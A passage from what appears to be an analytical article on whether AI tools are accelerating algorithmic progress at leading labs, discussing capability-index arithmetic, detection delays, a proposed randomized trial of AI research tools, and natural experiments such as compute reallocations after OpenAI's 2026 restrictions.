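This method depends on uncertain assumptions, however. If training compute also grew about fourfold a year before reasoning models, compute alone should have added nine points a year to the index, but the index rose by only six to eight. Either the best models' training compute grew more slowly then, or each doubling added less than 4.5 points. Even with an accurate remainder, we couldn't tell how much of it came from AI, because more researchers, more compute for experiments and better AI tools all help a lab find better algorithms.

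A real speed-up could also take a long time to detect. Suppose AI tools made algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast at every leading lab. With algorithms contributing 4.8 of the 14 points the index gains each year, the index would instead gain about 18. After six months the best model would be only about two points above the old trend, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for mid-November 2026 extends six points above it. A typical new model would not fall outside the interval for well over a year.

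### Data that would separate the causes

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment inside a lab. Researchers could give similar projects the same staff time and compute, then randomly assign each one either the latest AI tools or tools from a year earlier. They should measure how much each project reduces the compute a model needs to reach a given score, since lines of code and numbers of experiments can grow without any real progress. The lab could repeat the trial with each new generation of tools to see whether the advantage was growing.

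Repeating the trial with different compute budgets could also show whether better tools still make a difference when researchers have few chips for experiments. Most labs wouldn't want half their projects to use outdated tools, but even a trial on small models would be more informative than another chart of token use.

Without such a trial, outsiders would need monthly figures from each lab on research staff, compute for experiments, use of AI agents, and the efficiency gains that went into its main models. Epoch AI archives OpenAI's and Anthropic's job postings daily, which is a start on the staff figures, though not every posting leads to a hire. OpenAI supports a legal requirement for labs to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

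Interruptions can also help if they remove only one input. OpenAI's safety restrictions in August 2026 might have provided such a test, but researchers adapted too quickly. In the week after OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

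The recent surge in AI use may provide a better test, because use no longer grew in step with compute. Use of agents at OpenAI doubled about every month, while the company's compute spending tripled in a year. Growth in OpenAI's total compute may slow from 4.1 to 3.4 times a year. If growth in training compute did the same and nothing else changed, the ECI would rise about 13 points a year instead of 14. If it rose 18 or 20 points a year, compute would be an unlikely explanation, and AI's help with research would be a much stronger candidate.
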